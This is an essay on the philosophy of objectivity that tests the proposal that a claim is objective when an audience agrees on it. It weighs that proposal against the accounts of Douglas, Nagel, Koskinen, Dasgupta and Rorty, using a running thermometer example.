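# Defining objectivity as agreement within an audience

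## What "objective" means and what the agreement definition proposes

People describe claims, methods and one another as objective. They usually contrast objectivity with subjectivity, which covers tastes, moods and other things that depend on the observer. Scientists, judges and journalists aim to be objective, and in most professions "that's only subjective" is a criticism. Philosophers disagree about what makes a claim objective. Some hold that it must be true independently of any point of view. Others think it is enough that the speaker's audience agrees on it, and the agreement definition adopts this view. The definition is attractive because people can find out whether they agree, but the obvious worry is that whole populations have agreed on falsehoods.

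Philosophers of science long took objectivity to be faithfulness to the facts, or else freedom from values. Koskinen's *Values and Objectivity* (2025) describes a nearly unanimous rejection of both accounts. Some philosophers would now drop the word. Ian Hacking, whose view is summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, compared it to "true" and "real". Saying that it is true that the cat is on the mat is only a more abstract way of saying that the cat is on the mat. Hacking advised asking concrete questions instead, such as whether anyone had controlled a particular source of error. The agreement definition is one way to keep the word and give it a use.

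### Facts, persons and procedures

The word "objective" is confusing partly because it means different things when applied to facts, people and procedures. A fact is objective if it is mind-independent, meaning that it is true whatever anyone thinks about it. Mount Everest, for example, would exist even if nobody believed it did. A person is objective if they are unbiased, like a judge who would rule the same way if a friend were involved. A procedure is objective if it gives the same result whoever carries it out, like marking a multiple-choice test with an answer key.

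Something can easily be objective in one of these senses and not in another. A witness can be spiteful and still report a number plate correctly, or be fair-minded and misread it. If the test's answer key contains a mistake, every clerk will arrive at the same wrong score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* (2014) makes a coarser division, between "product objectivity" (the results represent the world accurately) and "process objectivity" (the methods don't depend on anyone's bias or social values). Here too, one kind doesn't guarantee the other, since methods free of bias and social values can still produce false results.

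The most demanding idea of mind-independence is Thomas Nagel's "view from nowhere". This is a conception of the world that does not depend on any particular observer's makeup or position. In *The Limits of Objectivity*, Nagel (1979) described how people move towards it by stepping back from their present view and forming a new one, in which the old view counts as an appearance.

In easy cases, nobody needs to distinguish between objective facts, objective persons and objective procedures. *Objectivity* (Hardie, 2016), a paper for people who work in child welfare, starts from the claim that there is a table in the room. Looking is a reliable procedure and personal attitudes hardly affect it, so everyone who looks reaches the same conclusion. The distinctions matter when a social worker has to decide what happened to a child. Honest and experienced colleagues may then disagree about which line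 of enquiry to pursue, and nobody can show that the dissenters' perception is faulty.

People usually call a claim objective because it states a mind-independent fact, an unbiased person made it, or a good procedure produced it. Under the agreement definition, a claim is objective because of agreement within its audience.

### Eight senses, two of them about agreement

In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, the philosopher of science Heather Douglas (2013) distinguishes eight senses of "objective", each based on something a person could examine before calling a result objective. Two concern people's interactions with the world, three concern an individual's reasoning, and three concern groups.

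- Manipulable: people can use the result as a tool and get reliable effects with it, as microscopists do with electrons.
- Convergent: several independent routes lead to the same result.
- Detached: the reasoner doesn't let wishes stand in for evidence.
- Value-free: the reasoner keeps all values out.
- Value-neutral: the reasoner takes a balanced position across the range of values in play.
- Procedural: whoever carries out the process gets the same outcome.
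- Concordant: observers, each judging individually, report the same thing.
- Interactive: people agree after criticising one another.

Each of these is a matter of degree. Douglas would drop the value-free sense, arguing that scientists have to decide which errors are worse, which requires values.

Concordant objectivity is agreement among competent observers, which can be checked by asking them whether a description fits. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine had this in mind when he wrote that "the requirement of intersubjectivity is what makes science objective", where "intersubjectivity" means that several people share something or can check it between them. Douglas adds that such agreement counts for more when the observers followed no fixed procedure, because they then had more chances to diverge. Agreement filters out individual quirks, but it doesn't protect against an illusion that affects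 the whole group or shared values that lead everyone to overlook the same thing.

Interactive objectivity takes more work. The participants have to argue and trace their disagreements to a source, in the hope that others will notice when someone sees a thing only because they want to see it. Helen Longino, another philosopher of science, listed conditions for doing this well: recognised places for criticism, shared standards, a community that changes its views in response, and equal intellectual authority among the participants. Deciding who can take part is hard. A discussion needs some shared competence, at least a common language. But the higher and more uniform the standard of competence, the more alike the participants become, and like-minded people can share a bias that none of them notices. Douglas calls this a deep tension and doesn't claim to remove it.

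Of the eight senses, the agreement definition is closest to the concordant one. It requires slightly more, because the audience must also regard the matter as closed. It requires less than the interactive sense, because five people who never discussed the question can produce the same count as five who argued about it for a week.

Douglas also argues that none of the eight senses can stand in for the others, which is an objection to any definition based on agreement alone. For example, a lone birdwatcher who identifies a bird by its colouring and then again by its song has convergent objectivity without any group. If Douglas is right, the agreement definition fails as an account of what English speakers mean by "objective". It can still be a proposal about how to use the word in some setting, to be judged by how useful it is.

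### The definition as a formula

According to the agreement definition, a claim is objective for an audience at a time if it is settled in that audience at that time. A claim is settled when all or nearly all of the audience accept it and treat it as needing no further defence. The audience is the people to whom someone addresses the claim and whose acceptance counts.

Four variables are enough to write this down. Let p be the claim, A the audience, t the time and θ (theta) the degree of agreement required, a number close to 1. Let s(p, A, t) be the share of the members of A who, at t, accept p and treat it as needing no further defence. Then:

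p is objective for A at t if and only if s(p, A, t) ≥ θ.

Under this definition, "objective" is a relation, like "taller", so "p is objective" is incomplete without an audience and a time. If θ is above one half, a claim and its denial can't both be objective for the same audience at the same time unless some member accepts both, because two groups that each include more than half the audience must overlap. But a claim can be objective for one audience and its denial objective for another. A claim can also be objective for an audience without being objective for every subgroup. If 95 people in 100 accept a claim and θ is 0.95, the claim is objective for the hundred but not for the five dissenters as an audience of their own, since none of them accepts it.

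For example, five people are sitting in a room where a thermometer on the wall reads 19 degrees Celsius. One says the room is cold, and two others agree. The remaining two have just come in from a run and find it pleasant. In this example, θ is 0.9.

All five people look at the thermometer and accept that it reads 19 without asking for an argument. The share is 5/5, or 1, so the claim is objective for these five people at that moment. For "the room is cold" the share is 3/5, or 0.6, and the claim is not objective for them. (With five people the share moves in steps of 0.2, so any threshold above 0.8 requires unanimity.) Everyone, including the runners, can also accept a third claim, that three of the five feel cold. This claim can be objective even though it is about feelings, because the formula sorts claims by how many people accept them, not by subject matter.

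If the runners leave and two more shivering people take their seats, the share who agree that "the room is cold" rises to 1, and the remark becomes objective for the new audience although the temperature hasn't changed. Anyone who regards coldness as a model of the subjective will count this against the definition. A defender can reply that people would still agree on the thermometer reading if the audience changed, but not on whether the room is cold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which the average north-easterner may find a day in Durham really hot and the average Mexican may find the same day very cold, but both will accept that it was 21 degrees. The reply seems fair, though it depends a good deal on which audience one picks.

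Even the number on the wall, which looks like bare fact and which five people easily accept, depends partly on agreement between instruments. The formula doesn't count instruments, however. A thermometer turns temperature into the length of a column of fluid, and early investigators couldn't test how the length depended on the temperature without a thermometer they already trusted. Mercury, air and water gave different results between the freezing and boiling points. According to Hasok Chang's history, which the encyclopedia follows, the investigators looked for the type of instrument whose specimens agreed best with one another, and chose air thermometers. They had to presuppose that a temperature has a single value. This method gave them a reliable instrument, but not necessarily the one that best tracks the real temperature. Douglas also warns against reading too much into matching numbers.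 A Celsius and a Fahrenheit figure always match, because a fixed rule converts one into the other. An infrared scan that came out close to the thermometer would be much better evidence.

Most people who value agreement value it as evidence, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objectivity* gives the usual argument. There are innumerable ways to be wrong about a thing, so two people who are both wrong will probably be wrong in different ways, and if they agree they are probably right. This argument is good when the two judged independently, but weak when they had the same teacher or looked at the same broken thermometer. The agreement definition makes the stronger claim that objectivity consists in agreement, rather than that agreement is evidence of it. *Objectivity* connects this idea with Immanuel Kant. If people can know things only as they appear to them, then universal agreement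 is the one plausible sense left for "objective". The Kantian version requires everyone to agree, perhaps under ideal conditions. The agreement definition requires only that an actual audience agree at a particular time, a weaker condition that Richard Rorty did much to make respectable.

### Four tests of usefulness

A definition of "objective" is useful here if people can apply it, it separates clear cases, it allows that an audience can be wrong, and it supports the force that Douglas finds in the word.

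The test of application comes from Douglas, who left out every sense of "objective" that nobody could check in practice. One of these was knowledge independent of all human thought. Douglas believes that the world exists independently of human knowers, but sees no way yet to establish that any piece of human knowledge does, except perhaps by meeting non-human knowers and comparing their knowledge with ours. The agreement definition is easy to apply when the audience is five people in a room. It is harder to apply to "the public" or "economists", because somebody has to decide who belongs, and people may say that they accept a claim when they don't.

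To separate clear cases, a definition must put the 19 degrees on one side and the cold on the other. It can fail by being too strict as well as too lax. Hardie points out that if only conclusive proofs and direct observations count as objective, nearly all of a child-welfare team's conclusions are non-objective, and the label doesn't help to distinguish the sound ones among them from the rest.

The definition needs to leave room for error because a whole audience can agree on something false. The online book Meaningness gives the example that for most of history almost everyone thought the sun was far smaller than the earth. Under the agreement definition, that false claim was objective for them. The same happens in the small room if the thermometer is stuck at 19 and the air is really at 16. The definition can allow for such errors only if "objective" does not imply "true". A member of the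 audience can then say, without contradiction, that everyone here has settled the matter and everyone may be mistaken. This is a drawback, because many people use "objective" to imply that a claim is true, and for them an objective falsehood makes no sense.

The last test concerns what people do when they call something objective. Douglas puts the common core of all the uses roughly as "I endorse this and you should too". Koskinen (2021) says more exactly that the speaker relies on the claim, and others can safely do so too, because someone has averted or reduced the important risks of error that come from human failings. Hardie notes that people also exclude anyone who disagrees with an objective conclusion from the group whose opinion counts, on the ground that there must be something wrong with their eyes. This habit would defeat the agreement definition, because if dissent were enough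 to remove a person from the audience, the share who agree would rise to 1 for any claim with at least one supporter.

Even without that abuse, it isn't clear that agreement can supply the "you should too". Members of the audience who already accept the claim don't need to be told this, but a sixth person who walks into the room does, and may fairly ask why the opinion of five strangers should count. If the claim is about the thermometer, the five can tell the newcomer to look at it. They have no such answer if they all happen to be shivering and say that the room is objectively cold, even though they are just as unanimous.

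## How strict the standard should be

A defender of the agreement definition can start from the trouble with a stricter one. If a claim has to hold from no point of view at all, nobody can call anything objective, and agreement may look like the best standard left. The argument runs:

1. A claim is objective only if someone makes it from a view from nowhere.
2. Every observer is somewhere, with a particular body, position, language and stock of beliefs.
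3. So no claim that anyone makes is objective.
4. Nobody can sort claims with a word that applies to none of them.
5. So "objective" sorts nothing.

Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2, and premise 2 is hard to deny. But anyone who reaches line 5 still has to decide whether to drop the word, lower the standard, or go back and ask whether premise 1 was plausible.

### Dropping the word

Gordon Seidoh Worley, in *Physics is Ultimately Subjective*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, accepts line 3. Worley argues that theories exist in people's heads and that people assess them there, just as they assess paintings. Physics seems objective because whether anyone likes general relativity has no bearing on how well it predicts. But people judge a theory by whether it matches what they observe, and that leaves very little room for different answers, whereas asking whether they like a painting leaves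 a lot. So nearly everyone ends up with the same physics, Worley says, and they mistake this high level of agreement for objectivity. When a commenter asked whether this meant that nothing is objective, Worley said that was generally correct. Worley would rather drop the word "objective" and speak of "things that no observer has yet found sufficiently strong evidence to disagree with".

The commenter gjm objected that Worley's sense of "objective" makes the word useless, because nothing could ever qualify. gjm borrows an idea from the philosopher David Chalmers about the film *The Matrix*. Suppose everyone is a brain in a vat, living in a simulated world. In one sense nothing in that world is real, but its inhabitants would still find black swans if they explored it, and would never find unicorns, so they would want a word for the difference. Similarly, physics differs from taste in art even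 if neither is objective in some exalted sense. Another commenter mentioned a shepherd's tally, where the number of stones in the bucket sometimes matches the number of sheep in the field. People still need a word for that match, even if they can't call it objectivity.

This is a good objection to a definition, though it doesn't refute line 3. "Unicorn" applies to nothing but is still a useful word, because somebody had to look before anyone could say that there were none. With Worley's strict sense there is no need to look, so calling a claim "not objective" gives no information about it. Worley more or less agrees, which is why the post ends by proposing to give the word up. Worley chose the strict sense because surprisingly many people, when pressed, turn out to think that they perceive the world exactly as it is. They do need correcting, but it would be enough to tell them that observers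 make mistakes.

It also doesn't follow from "theories are in our heads" that "physics is subjective". A third commenter on Worley's post explained why in terms of computer functions. A function that rates art takes the viewer as an input, while one that rates the accuracy of a physical theory takes only the theory and the world. Human brains have to compute both, and may compute them badly, but that doesn't make the brain an input to the second. Dasgupta (2025) makes a similar point about a square in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*. Someone's personal values may influence how they measure the figure, but not whether it is square.

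Premise 1 has two readings. If it is about the person who makes the claim, nobody meets the standard, but it's unclear why the person's limits should apply to the claim. If it is about what makes the claim true, someone in a particular position can still make a claim whose truth doesn't depend on that position. Worley responded by asking how anyone could know that a claim is of this kind, except through some observer's evidence. Nobody could, but this shows only that people can't be certain which claims are objective. A definition that demanded certainty would be too strict for a different reason.

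### Nagel's direction of travel

Nagel treats objectivity as a method of understanding in which people step back from their own view, and can do so repeatedly to reach a more objective one. Nagel does not require a view to reach the view from nowhere to count as objective. In Nagel's account of how people came to understand the physical world, they first saw that their perceptions are effects of things acting on their bodies. Then they realised that the properties causing these perceptions also act on other things and could exist with nobody perceiving them, so the properties need not resemble the way they look or feel. Finally, people tried to describe these properties without relying on how they appear to any kind of perceiver, which left a description of structure without colours, smells or tastes. Nagel thought that creatures with quite different senses might share this physics if they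 could reason and handle numbers.

A view can become more objective without becoming fully detached. In the essay "Subjective and Objective", Nagel wrote of a "direction of movement toward greater objectivity" and called full detachment an "unreachable ideal". *How To Achieve the Objective View From Nowhere* (Murphy, 2026) quotes the essay at length. Nagel's 1986 book *The View from Nowhere* gives an explicitly comparative definition, which Dasgupta quotes: one way of thinking is more objective than another if it relies less on the individual's makeup and position, or on what type of creature the individual is. Nagel therefore accepts premise 2 and does not need premise 1.

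Dasgupta's examples show what the stages might look like. Whether the salt is to the right of the pepper depends on where a person is sitting. Whether a joke is funny presumably depends on the sensibilities of a culture. On one theory of colour, whether something is red depends on how it looks to typical human beings, so it doesn't vary between cultures, though it might between species. Whether a figure is square depends on none of these things (Dasgupta sets aside a complication from relativity theory).

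On this scale, "the air is at 19 degrees" is more objective than "the room is cold", even when everyone present feels cold. Under the agreement definition, the first statement could not be more objective than the second, because everyone present would agree that the room is cold.

Murphy objects that nobody could tell whether they were 50 or 99 per cent of the way to Nagel's ideal. They probably couldn't, but they don't need to know this to compare two claims, just as a walker with a compass can tell that one village is further north than another without knowing the distance to the pole. A more serious limit is that some pairs of claims may have no order. The claim about the salt depends on where a person sits, the claim that asparagus is tasty depends on a person's tastes, and it isn't obvious which dependence is smaller.

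Nagel also didn't think that more detachment is always better. The physical description leaves out what experiences are like for the creatures that have them. Bernard Williams, in *A Passion for the Beyond*, a review of Nagel's 1986 book, mentions Nagel's question of how scrambled eggs taste to a cockroach. Nagel concluded that any objective conception of the world will be incomplete, and that some things are best understood from a less detached standpoint. Williams took this to mean that objectivity, for Nagel, is a style of understanding and not a way in which some things exist. If so, calling a claim less objective doesn't imply that it's false or about something unreal.

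### Flat enough

The argument from strictness sounds most convincing when it's about people. *Objectivity as equivocating fulcrum*, an essay prompted by a 2026 dispute over humanities scholarship, compares "objective", said of a person, with "flat". Both are absolute gradable adjectives, which means that things can have more or less of the quality, up to a maximum. ("Tall" is gradable but not absolute, because nothing could be perfectly tall.) Few tables, if any, are perfectly flat, but people can still truly say that a table is flat, because they usually mean that it's flat enough for what they want to do with it. The same table can be flat enough for dinner but not for billiards.

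A perfectly objective person would have no desires, interests or beliefs, since all of these can bias an enquiry. No human being is like that, so nobody is objective in the strict sense. It doesn't follow that nobody is objective in the ordinary sense, or that every thinker is hopelessly biased and not to be trusted, as some people conclude. A table can hold a plate without being perfectly flat. The essay describes a further slide, from "nobody is objective" to "there are no objective facts", or none that anyone could know. This changes the subject as well as the strictness, because it moves from people to facts, which don't have desires or interests.

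The philosopher Nick Shackel named this style of arguing "motte and bailey", after a medieval castle whose defenders occupy pleasant open ground, the bailey, and retreat to a fortified position, the motte, when attacked. Here the arguer claims that nobody can know anything objectively, then retreats to the safer claim that everyone has some bias. Worley accuses the other side of claiming that a thing doesn't depend on observers at all, then retreating to the safer claim that it seems the same to all known observers. Both accusations may well be fair. Anyone can avoid the mistake by keeping to one standard throughout the argument.

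*Objectivity as equivocating fulcrum* answers the general argument against objectivity with the example of its author holding up a hand and saying "Here's a hand". The author admits to plenty of biases, but none of them threatens the author's knowledge that the hand is there. A sceptic about the external world will not accept this, and it's about the easiest case there is. It doesn't show that historians or literary critics have objective knowledge, and the paper doesn't claim that it does. But if objectivity is possible in some cases, someone who rejects a particular claim has to find something wrong with that claim, not just say that objectivity is impossible.

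People decide how flat a billiard table has to be, but their agreement doesn't make a given table that flat. If everyone in the pub agrees that the table is fine but the balls keep curving towards the same corner, they are all wrong by their own standard. This matters for the agreement definition because an audience can set a modest standard for objectivity and still be wrong about whether something meets it.

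### Averting the errors people are prone to

Koskinen's standard is modest in this way. It requires someone to have dealt with the important risks of human error. In *Objectivity in contexts*, Koskinen (2020) lists four conditions that most philosophers who want to keep the word "objectivity" seem to accept. An account of scientific objectivity should not refer to things as they are independently of us, because then nobody could apply it. It should allow objective results to turn out wrong. It should let objectivity come in degrees. It should also be usable in very different settings, from experimental sciences whose results fail to replicate to ethnography in which the people studied take part.

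The agreement definition does fairly well on this list. It doesn't refer to things as they are in themselves, and it allows a settled claim to be false. The share of people who accept a claim can rise and fall, and any setting with people in it has an audience. If the definition is a worse standard than Koskinen's, that must be because it counts how many people in an audience accept a claim.

Koskinen measures objectivity by the dangers that research avoids. Measuring it by good qualities of research, such as accuracy and thoroughness, would in Koskinen's view stretch the word too far. Suppose a researcher overlooks some relevant data out of ignorance and takes account of it as soon as a colleague points it out. The omission made the research worse, but it would be odd to say that the research lacked objectivity. People talk about objectivity when the risk is persistent and comes from the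 way people are: wishful thinking, idiosyncrasy, cognitive bias, or a bias that a whole group shares.

The last of these most clearly distinguishes Koskinen's standard from agreement, because agreement doesn't remove a shared bias. Koskinen examines one method of reducing this risk. Researchers in anthropology, the history of science and the sociology of science often decline to judge whether the beliefs they study are true. Anthropologists do this to avoid measuring another society's beliefs against those of their own, and historians do it to avoid treating past science as a series of steps towards the present. Koskinen argues that the method works only when researchers are distant enough from the people and ideas they study.

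Under Koskinen's standard, the people in the room with the thermometer would look for anything that could have misled all of them. All five may have misjudged the temperature because they had been sitting still. Reading the thermometer guards against that error, and reading a second one would probably show whether the first was stuck. One person who checks both does more to make the claim objective than the other four do by agreeing.

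Koskinen acknowledges that the account doesn't determine which risks are important, or whether anyone has reduced them enough. Researchers disagree about this, partly because they value different things, so two people can both accept Koskinen's account and still argue about whether a result is objective. They will at least be arguing about identifiable errors. Burch and Furman, in *Objectivity in science and law*, use the account to rescue the ideal of objectivity in both fields.

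Sandra Harding, a philosopher of science whose view Koskinen summarises, sets a standard that is nearer to agreement and much harder to meet. According to Harding, a claim tested within only one scientific framework is at best weakly objective. It becomes strongly objective when people in many social positions, possibly all of them, have tested and accepted it, each with their own values and assumptions. Agreement among people who all start from the same assumptions is therefore not enough.

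### Dasgupta's argument against full independence

Someone might still want a stricter standard, a way of describing the world that doesn't depend on the people describing it. Dasgupta argues that this involves more than most of its supporters realise. Dasgupta's conclusion resembles line 3, but the argument doesn't rely on observers having locations and bodies, so gjm's complaint about a useless definition doesn't refute it.

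Dasgupta distinguishes two ways in which a judgement can reflect the person who makes it. Its truth may depend on a point of view, as with the salt and the pepper, or its concepts may, as with the off-side rule in football. A striker is off-side if she was closer to the opponents' goal than the second-last opponent when a teammate passed the ball (Dasgupta simplifies the rule a little). Whether she was off-side depends only on where the players were, but people invented the rule. In 1866 it referred to the third-last opponent, and nothing in the world apart from human enjoyment makes the newer version better. "Electrons are negatively charged" seems different. One would like to say that the world is itself divided into electrons and other things, or, as philosophers put it, that the concept of an electron "carves at the joints".

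Following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, suppose we call a thing "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. Suppose we also call a thing a "gremerald" if it is an emerald and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is a sapphire and nobody does. A team of geologists could then report that all gremeralds are grue. The report would be true, but the team would seem to be thinking about the wrong properties.

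Dasgupta asks what could make it wrong, independently of human habits, to think in terms of grue rather than green. Suppose that green is a "natural" property and grue isn't, and that it's right to think in terms of natural properties. Now imagine a community, the Gruesters, who prefer grue. They can truly say that grue has another property, "graturalness", which green lacks, and that it's "gright" to think in terms of gratural properties. The two communities are in matching positions, each with a word of approval for its own concepts. Only a further fact could make one set of concepts really right. That fact can't be about either community's customs, because the other community has customs too. It also can't be an ordinary feature of naturalness, because graturalness will have a corresponding feature, and someone would have to explain why the first matters and the second doesn't. At some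 point something must matter, and not because of anything else. Dasgupta calls this primitive normativity, and doubts that there is any.

The same problem affects truth as well as concepts. If a judgement is objective because its truth depends on the world and not on the thinker, we need a line between world and thinker. If the world has no joints, that line is another human convention. Another community could count the squareness of a figure as a fact about whoever is thinking of it. Dasgupta grants that this would strike us as utterly insane, but without joints nothing in the world makes it a mistake.

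Readers may reject the requirement that naturalness be right as well as real. On a view that Dasgupta associates with the philosopher David Armstrong, a few properties correspond to real entities called universals. Green might have one and grue not. Dasgupta accepts that this would be a genuine difference between green and grue, but replies that it gives nobody a reason to think in terms of green. A person who only wanted to know whether one of them has a special status in the world could be content with the difference, without needing such a reason. However, Douglas hears "you should too" in the word "objectivity", so it would not be very surprising if its meaning included an "ought".

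Even if the argument succeeds, it removes less objectivity than one might expect. Dasgupta allows that some judgements remain objective in a "thin sense", meaning that they reflect the world given the line people happen to draw between themselves and it. The judgement that a player is offside is objective in this sense. Dasgupta notes that people can still say the referee made a mistake, although the decision is final for the match. They could say so even if the players and the whole crowd had agreed with the referee, because people can change the offside rule, but their agreement doesn't determine where the striker was.

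### What each mistake costs

When the standard is too high, nothing meets it, so the good and the bad get the same label. If someone complains that a judge favours friends, it is true but unhelpful to reply that no judge is perfectly objective. People also tend to apply an impossible standard selectively, which lets them discredit whomever they choose. Koskinen reports an example from Elisabeth Lloyd, a philosopher of science. Philosophers had largely given up the idea of impartial access to the "Really Real", but many still appealed to it when they accused feminist philosophers of lacking objectivity.

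A standard can also be too low. Nearly everyone wants objectivity to help settle disagreements, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, people could settle them by a rule that the person of higher rank is always right. If the losers came to accept the results, the agreement definition would count those results as objective. The definition also has a more general problem. Unless something restricts the choice of audience, the supporters of any belief can count as an audience of their own, which makes every local belief objective for somebody.

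The standards give different verdicts on four versions of the thermometer example:

| Situation | View from nowhere | Koskinen's standard | Dasgupta's thin sense | Agreement definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five accept that the air is at 19 degrees, and two independent thermometers match | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All five are shivering and accept that the room is cold | No | No | No | Yes |
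| All five accept that the air is at 19 degrees, but their only thermometer is stuck and the air is at 16 | No | No | Yes, though the claim is false | Yes |
| One person has measured 16 degrees with three good instruments, and the other four don't believe it | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Whether a claim is objective in the thin sense depends on what it is about, so a false claim can be objective in this sense. Under Koskinen's standard, objectivity depends on how much care people took. Either might be better for a given purpose, and both can be used to sort the cases without a view from nowhere.

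The argument from strictness therefore supports a less strict standard, but not any particular one. To reach the agreement definition, a defender must also assume that agreement is all that's left once the view from nowhere is rejected. Worley comes close to assuming this, but gjm, who gives counterexamples in which agreement or objectivity occurs without the other, denies it. The middle standards are good evidence that gjm is right.

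One promising reply for a defender is that somebody has to decide which risks of error are important and how flat is flat enough, and the audience is an obvious candidate. But an audience's decision to check a thermometer doesn't determine what it will read. The defender would have to argue that the reading, too, is ultimately a matter of what people accept, and that there is nothing beyond that acceptance for their claim to match.

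## Putting agreement in the place of correspondence

The American philosopher Richard Rorty (1931–2007) argued for something close to this. He was a pragmatist, and pragmatists judge ideas by what people can do with them. He argued against the view, held by many philosophers, that truth consists in correspondence, the relation of fitting the facts. His essay "Solidarity or Objectivity?", included in the 1991 collection *Objectivity, Relativism, and Truth*, begins with two ways in which people try to make sense of their lives. Some tell the story of what they contributed to a community, which Rorty calls the desire for solidarity. Others describe themselves as standing in some relation to a reality independent of any particular people, which he calls the desire for objectivity. Someone who seeks solidarity doesn't ask how the community's practices relate to anything outside it. Rorty thought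 that people could do without the desire for objectivity, and could explain whatever was sensible in it in terms of the desire for solidarity.

### From comparing to persuading

The argument starts from how people check their beliefs. Someone who doubts that the air is at 19 degrees can look at the thermometer, but looking only gives them another belief, that the thermometer reads 19. They can test that belief by looking again or using a second instrument, but this only gives them more beliefs. They never compare a belief with the temperature itself. In Rorty's words, there is "no way to get outside our beliefs and our language".

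Rorty relied here on arguments from two other American philosophers, Wilfrid Sellars and Quine. Sellars argued that causing a belief is different from justifying it. Light from the thermometer causes a person to believe something when it strikes the eye, but a light wave isn't a reason. Quine argued that experience bears on people's beliefs only as a whole. A person surprised by the reading can give up their belief about the air, their belief that the thermometer works, or their belief that they read it properly. So nobody can pick out the support that the world gives to a single belief. In *Does Rorty's Pragmatism Undermine Itself?*, Tartaglia treats these two arguments together as the core of Rorty's case.

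If nobody can compare beliefs with the world, Rorty continues, nobody can use correspondence to guide an inquiry. Suppose a hospital tells its doctors that their diagnoses must be well supported and must also be true. The doctors know how to obey the first half of the instruction, by ordering tests and asking colleagues. There is nothing further they can do to obey the second half. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Rorty* (2001), this is why Rorty denied that truth is a goal over and above justification. (Rorty did leave "true" a cautionary use, as a reminder that a justified belief may turn out to be wrong, though critics such as John McDowell wanted more from the word.)

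Inquirers can justify their beliefs to other people, answer the objections, and then look for more people to convince. Knowledge becomes "a matter of conversation and of social practice". So anyone who wants an objectivity that they can pursue must want as much intersubjective agreement as possible. They now hope only to bring more people into their community, rather than to escape from it.

This view doesn't deny that the world exists. When Galileo looked through the telescope, Rorty says, light waves pressing on his eyeball provided "brute physical resistance." Rorty also allows that the world can settle the choice between competing sentences once people have a language to state them in. Five people who already use the Celsius scale can't choose the number they see. But the world doesn't make the Celsius scale, or any other way of describing things, the right one.

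### Galileo and Bellarmine

Rorty's best-known example comes from his 1979 book *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature*. Galileo had observed the moons of Jupiter and the phases of Venus, which were hard to fit into the old astronomy with its unmoving earth. Cardinal Bellarmine, who defended the old astronomy for the Vatican, would endorse the new one as a useful calculating device, as long as Galileo made clear that the earth didn't literally move. The Bible seemed to rule out a moving earth, but Galileo answered that the relevant passages were poetic.

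Rorty thought Galileo and Bellarmine were arguing about what counts as evidence. People now regard scripture as irrelevant to astronomy, but that rule didn't exist then, so Rorty denied that Bellarmine was being "illogical or unscientific". Galileo won the argument, later generations adopted his standards, and by those standards he had been right.

Paul Boghossian, whose *Fear of Knowledge* (2006) attacks this account, thinks that Bellarmine and Galileo had the same standards. Bellarmine learned what was in the Bible by reading it with his own eyes, expected the text to be the same the next day, and worked out its implications by ordinary deduction. On this reading, they disagreed only about the Bible's origins and nature. Tartaglia replies that both men thought the Bible came from God and agreed about the relevant facts. Bellarmine granted that the new astronomy gave a better mathematical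 explanation of the observations. Galileo granted that the literal wording of some passages favoured the old astronomy, and even that the new one seemed to contradict the senses. They differed over whether the observations should guide the reading of the Bible or the other way round.

Tartaglia's account of the history is probably the better one, but the lack of a shared rule shows only that Galileo and Bellarmine couldn't settle their dispute by appealing to one. Venus had phases regardless of who won. Under the agreement definition, "the earth stands still" was presumably objective for Bellarmine's colleagues, and Rorty would not have been satisfied with that conclusion.

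### What Rorty adds to agreement

Rorty wanted inquirers to widen the group they call "us" by persuasion rather than force, but defining objectivity as agreement requires neither the widening nor the persuasion.

Widening the group lets Rorty distinguish the claim that a room is cold from a thermometer reading. Five shivering people can agree that the room is cold, but a follower of Rorty would ask the runners too, and the claim about the cold would then lose support while the thermometer reading kept it. This brings Rorty closer to Nagel than one might expect, because both describe a direction in which people can keep moving. Nagel's thinkers step back from their own view, while Rorty's talk to people who don't share it.

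Suppose four people accept a claim and one doesn't. The four can convince the dissenter, send the dissenter home, or make life unpleasant until the dissenter gives in. The formula gives a share of 1 in all three cases, provided the bullied person really comes to accept the claim. Threats often produce only pretence, but a generation of censorship and one-sided schooling can produce sincere belief. Rorty did not want to call that objectivity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rorty admired science for its success in building institutions that favour a democratic exchange of views.

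Without these commitments, someone who wants a claim to be objective has no reason to add another person to the audience or to listen to a dissenter.

It's not obvious that Rorty is entitled to the additions. Someone who believes in correspondence can easily explain why persuasion is better than force. A threat works equally well for true and false claims, and evidence usually doesn't. They can also say that a wider group is more likely to include someone who will notice a mistake. Rorty can't offer these as the ultimate reasons. He appealed to politics instead, hoping that a culture without correspondence would be more liberal and would lose "a few more excuses for fanaticism and intolerance". That may be a good reason to like persuasion, but it doesn't follow from the premise that nobody can compare a belief with the world. A censor could accept that premise too, and Rorty's critic Hilary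 Putnam pointed out that Mussolini spoke in favor of pragmatism.

### Whether correspondence drops out

Rorty "wholeheartedly" agreed with Putnam that realism, like relativism, is "an impossible attempt to view the world from Nowhere", but they disagreed about what follows. First Things' *Rorty, the disappointed realist* quotes Putnam as saying that it makes no sense to stand outside one's thoughts and compare them with reality as it is in itself, but that this is no reason to be sceptical about representation "in a perfectly everyday sense". Putnam called Rorty's scepticism "the flip side of the craving for an unintelligible kind of certainty". The same mistake appears in the argument that nobody is perfectly objective.

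In the thermometer example, the dial is stuck at 19 while the air is at 16. One of the five people gets suspicious and fetches another thermometer. Rorty is right that this person is only using one belief to test another. But they don't fetch a sixth person, who would look at the same dial and agree with everyone else. Presumably they think that a working thermometer responds to the air, and that the sixth person's opinion would respond only to the broken one. Simon Blackburn, whom Tartaglia quotes, makes the same point about the physicist Michael Faraday, who designed instruments to detect electrostatic charge, not the approval of his peers.

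So correspondence does play a part, even though nobody can check it directly. People choose which checks to make because they think some beliefs fit the air and others don't. Rorty could answer that trusting thermometers is just another community practice. It is, but in this practice the air's temperature determines the answer. Likewise, "Make sure it's true" doesn't give the hospital's doctors an extra test to run, but they chose their tests for what those tests reveal about patients. If a patient got worse, they would look for a mistake even if every colleague had accepted the diagnosis.

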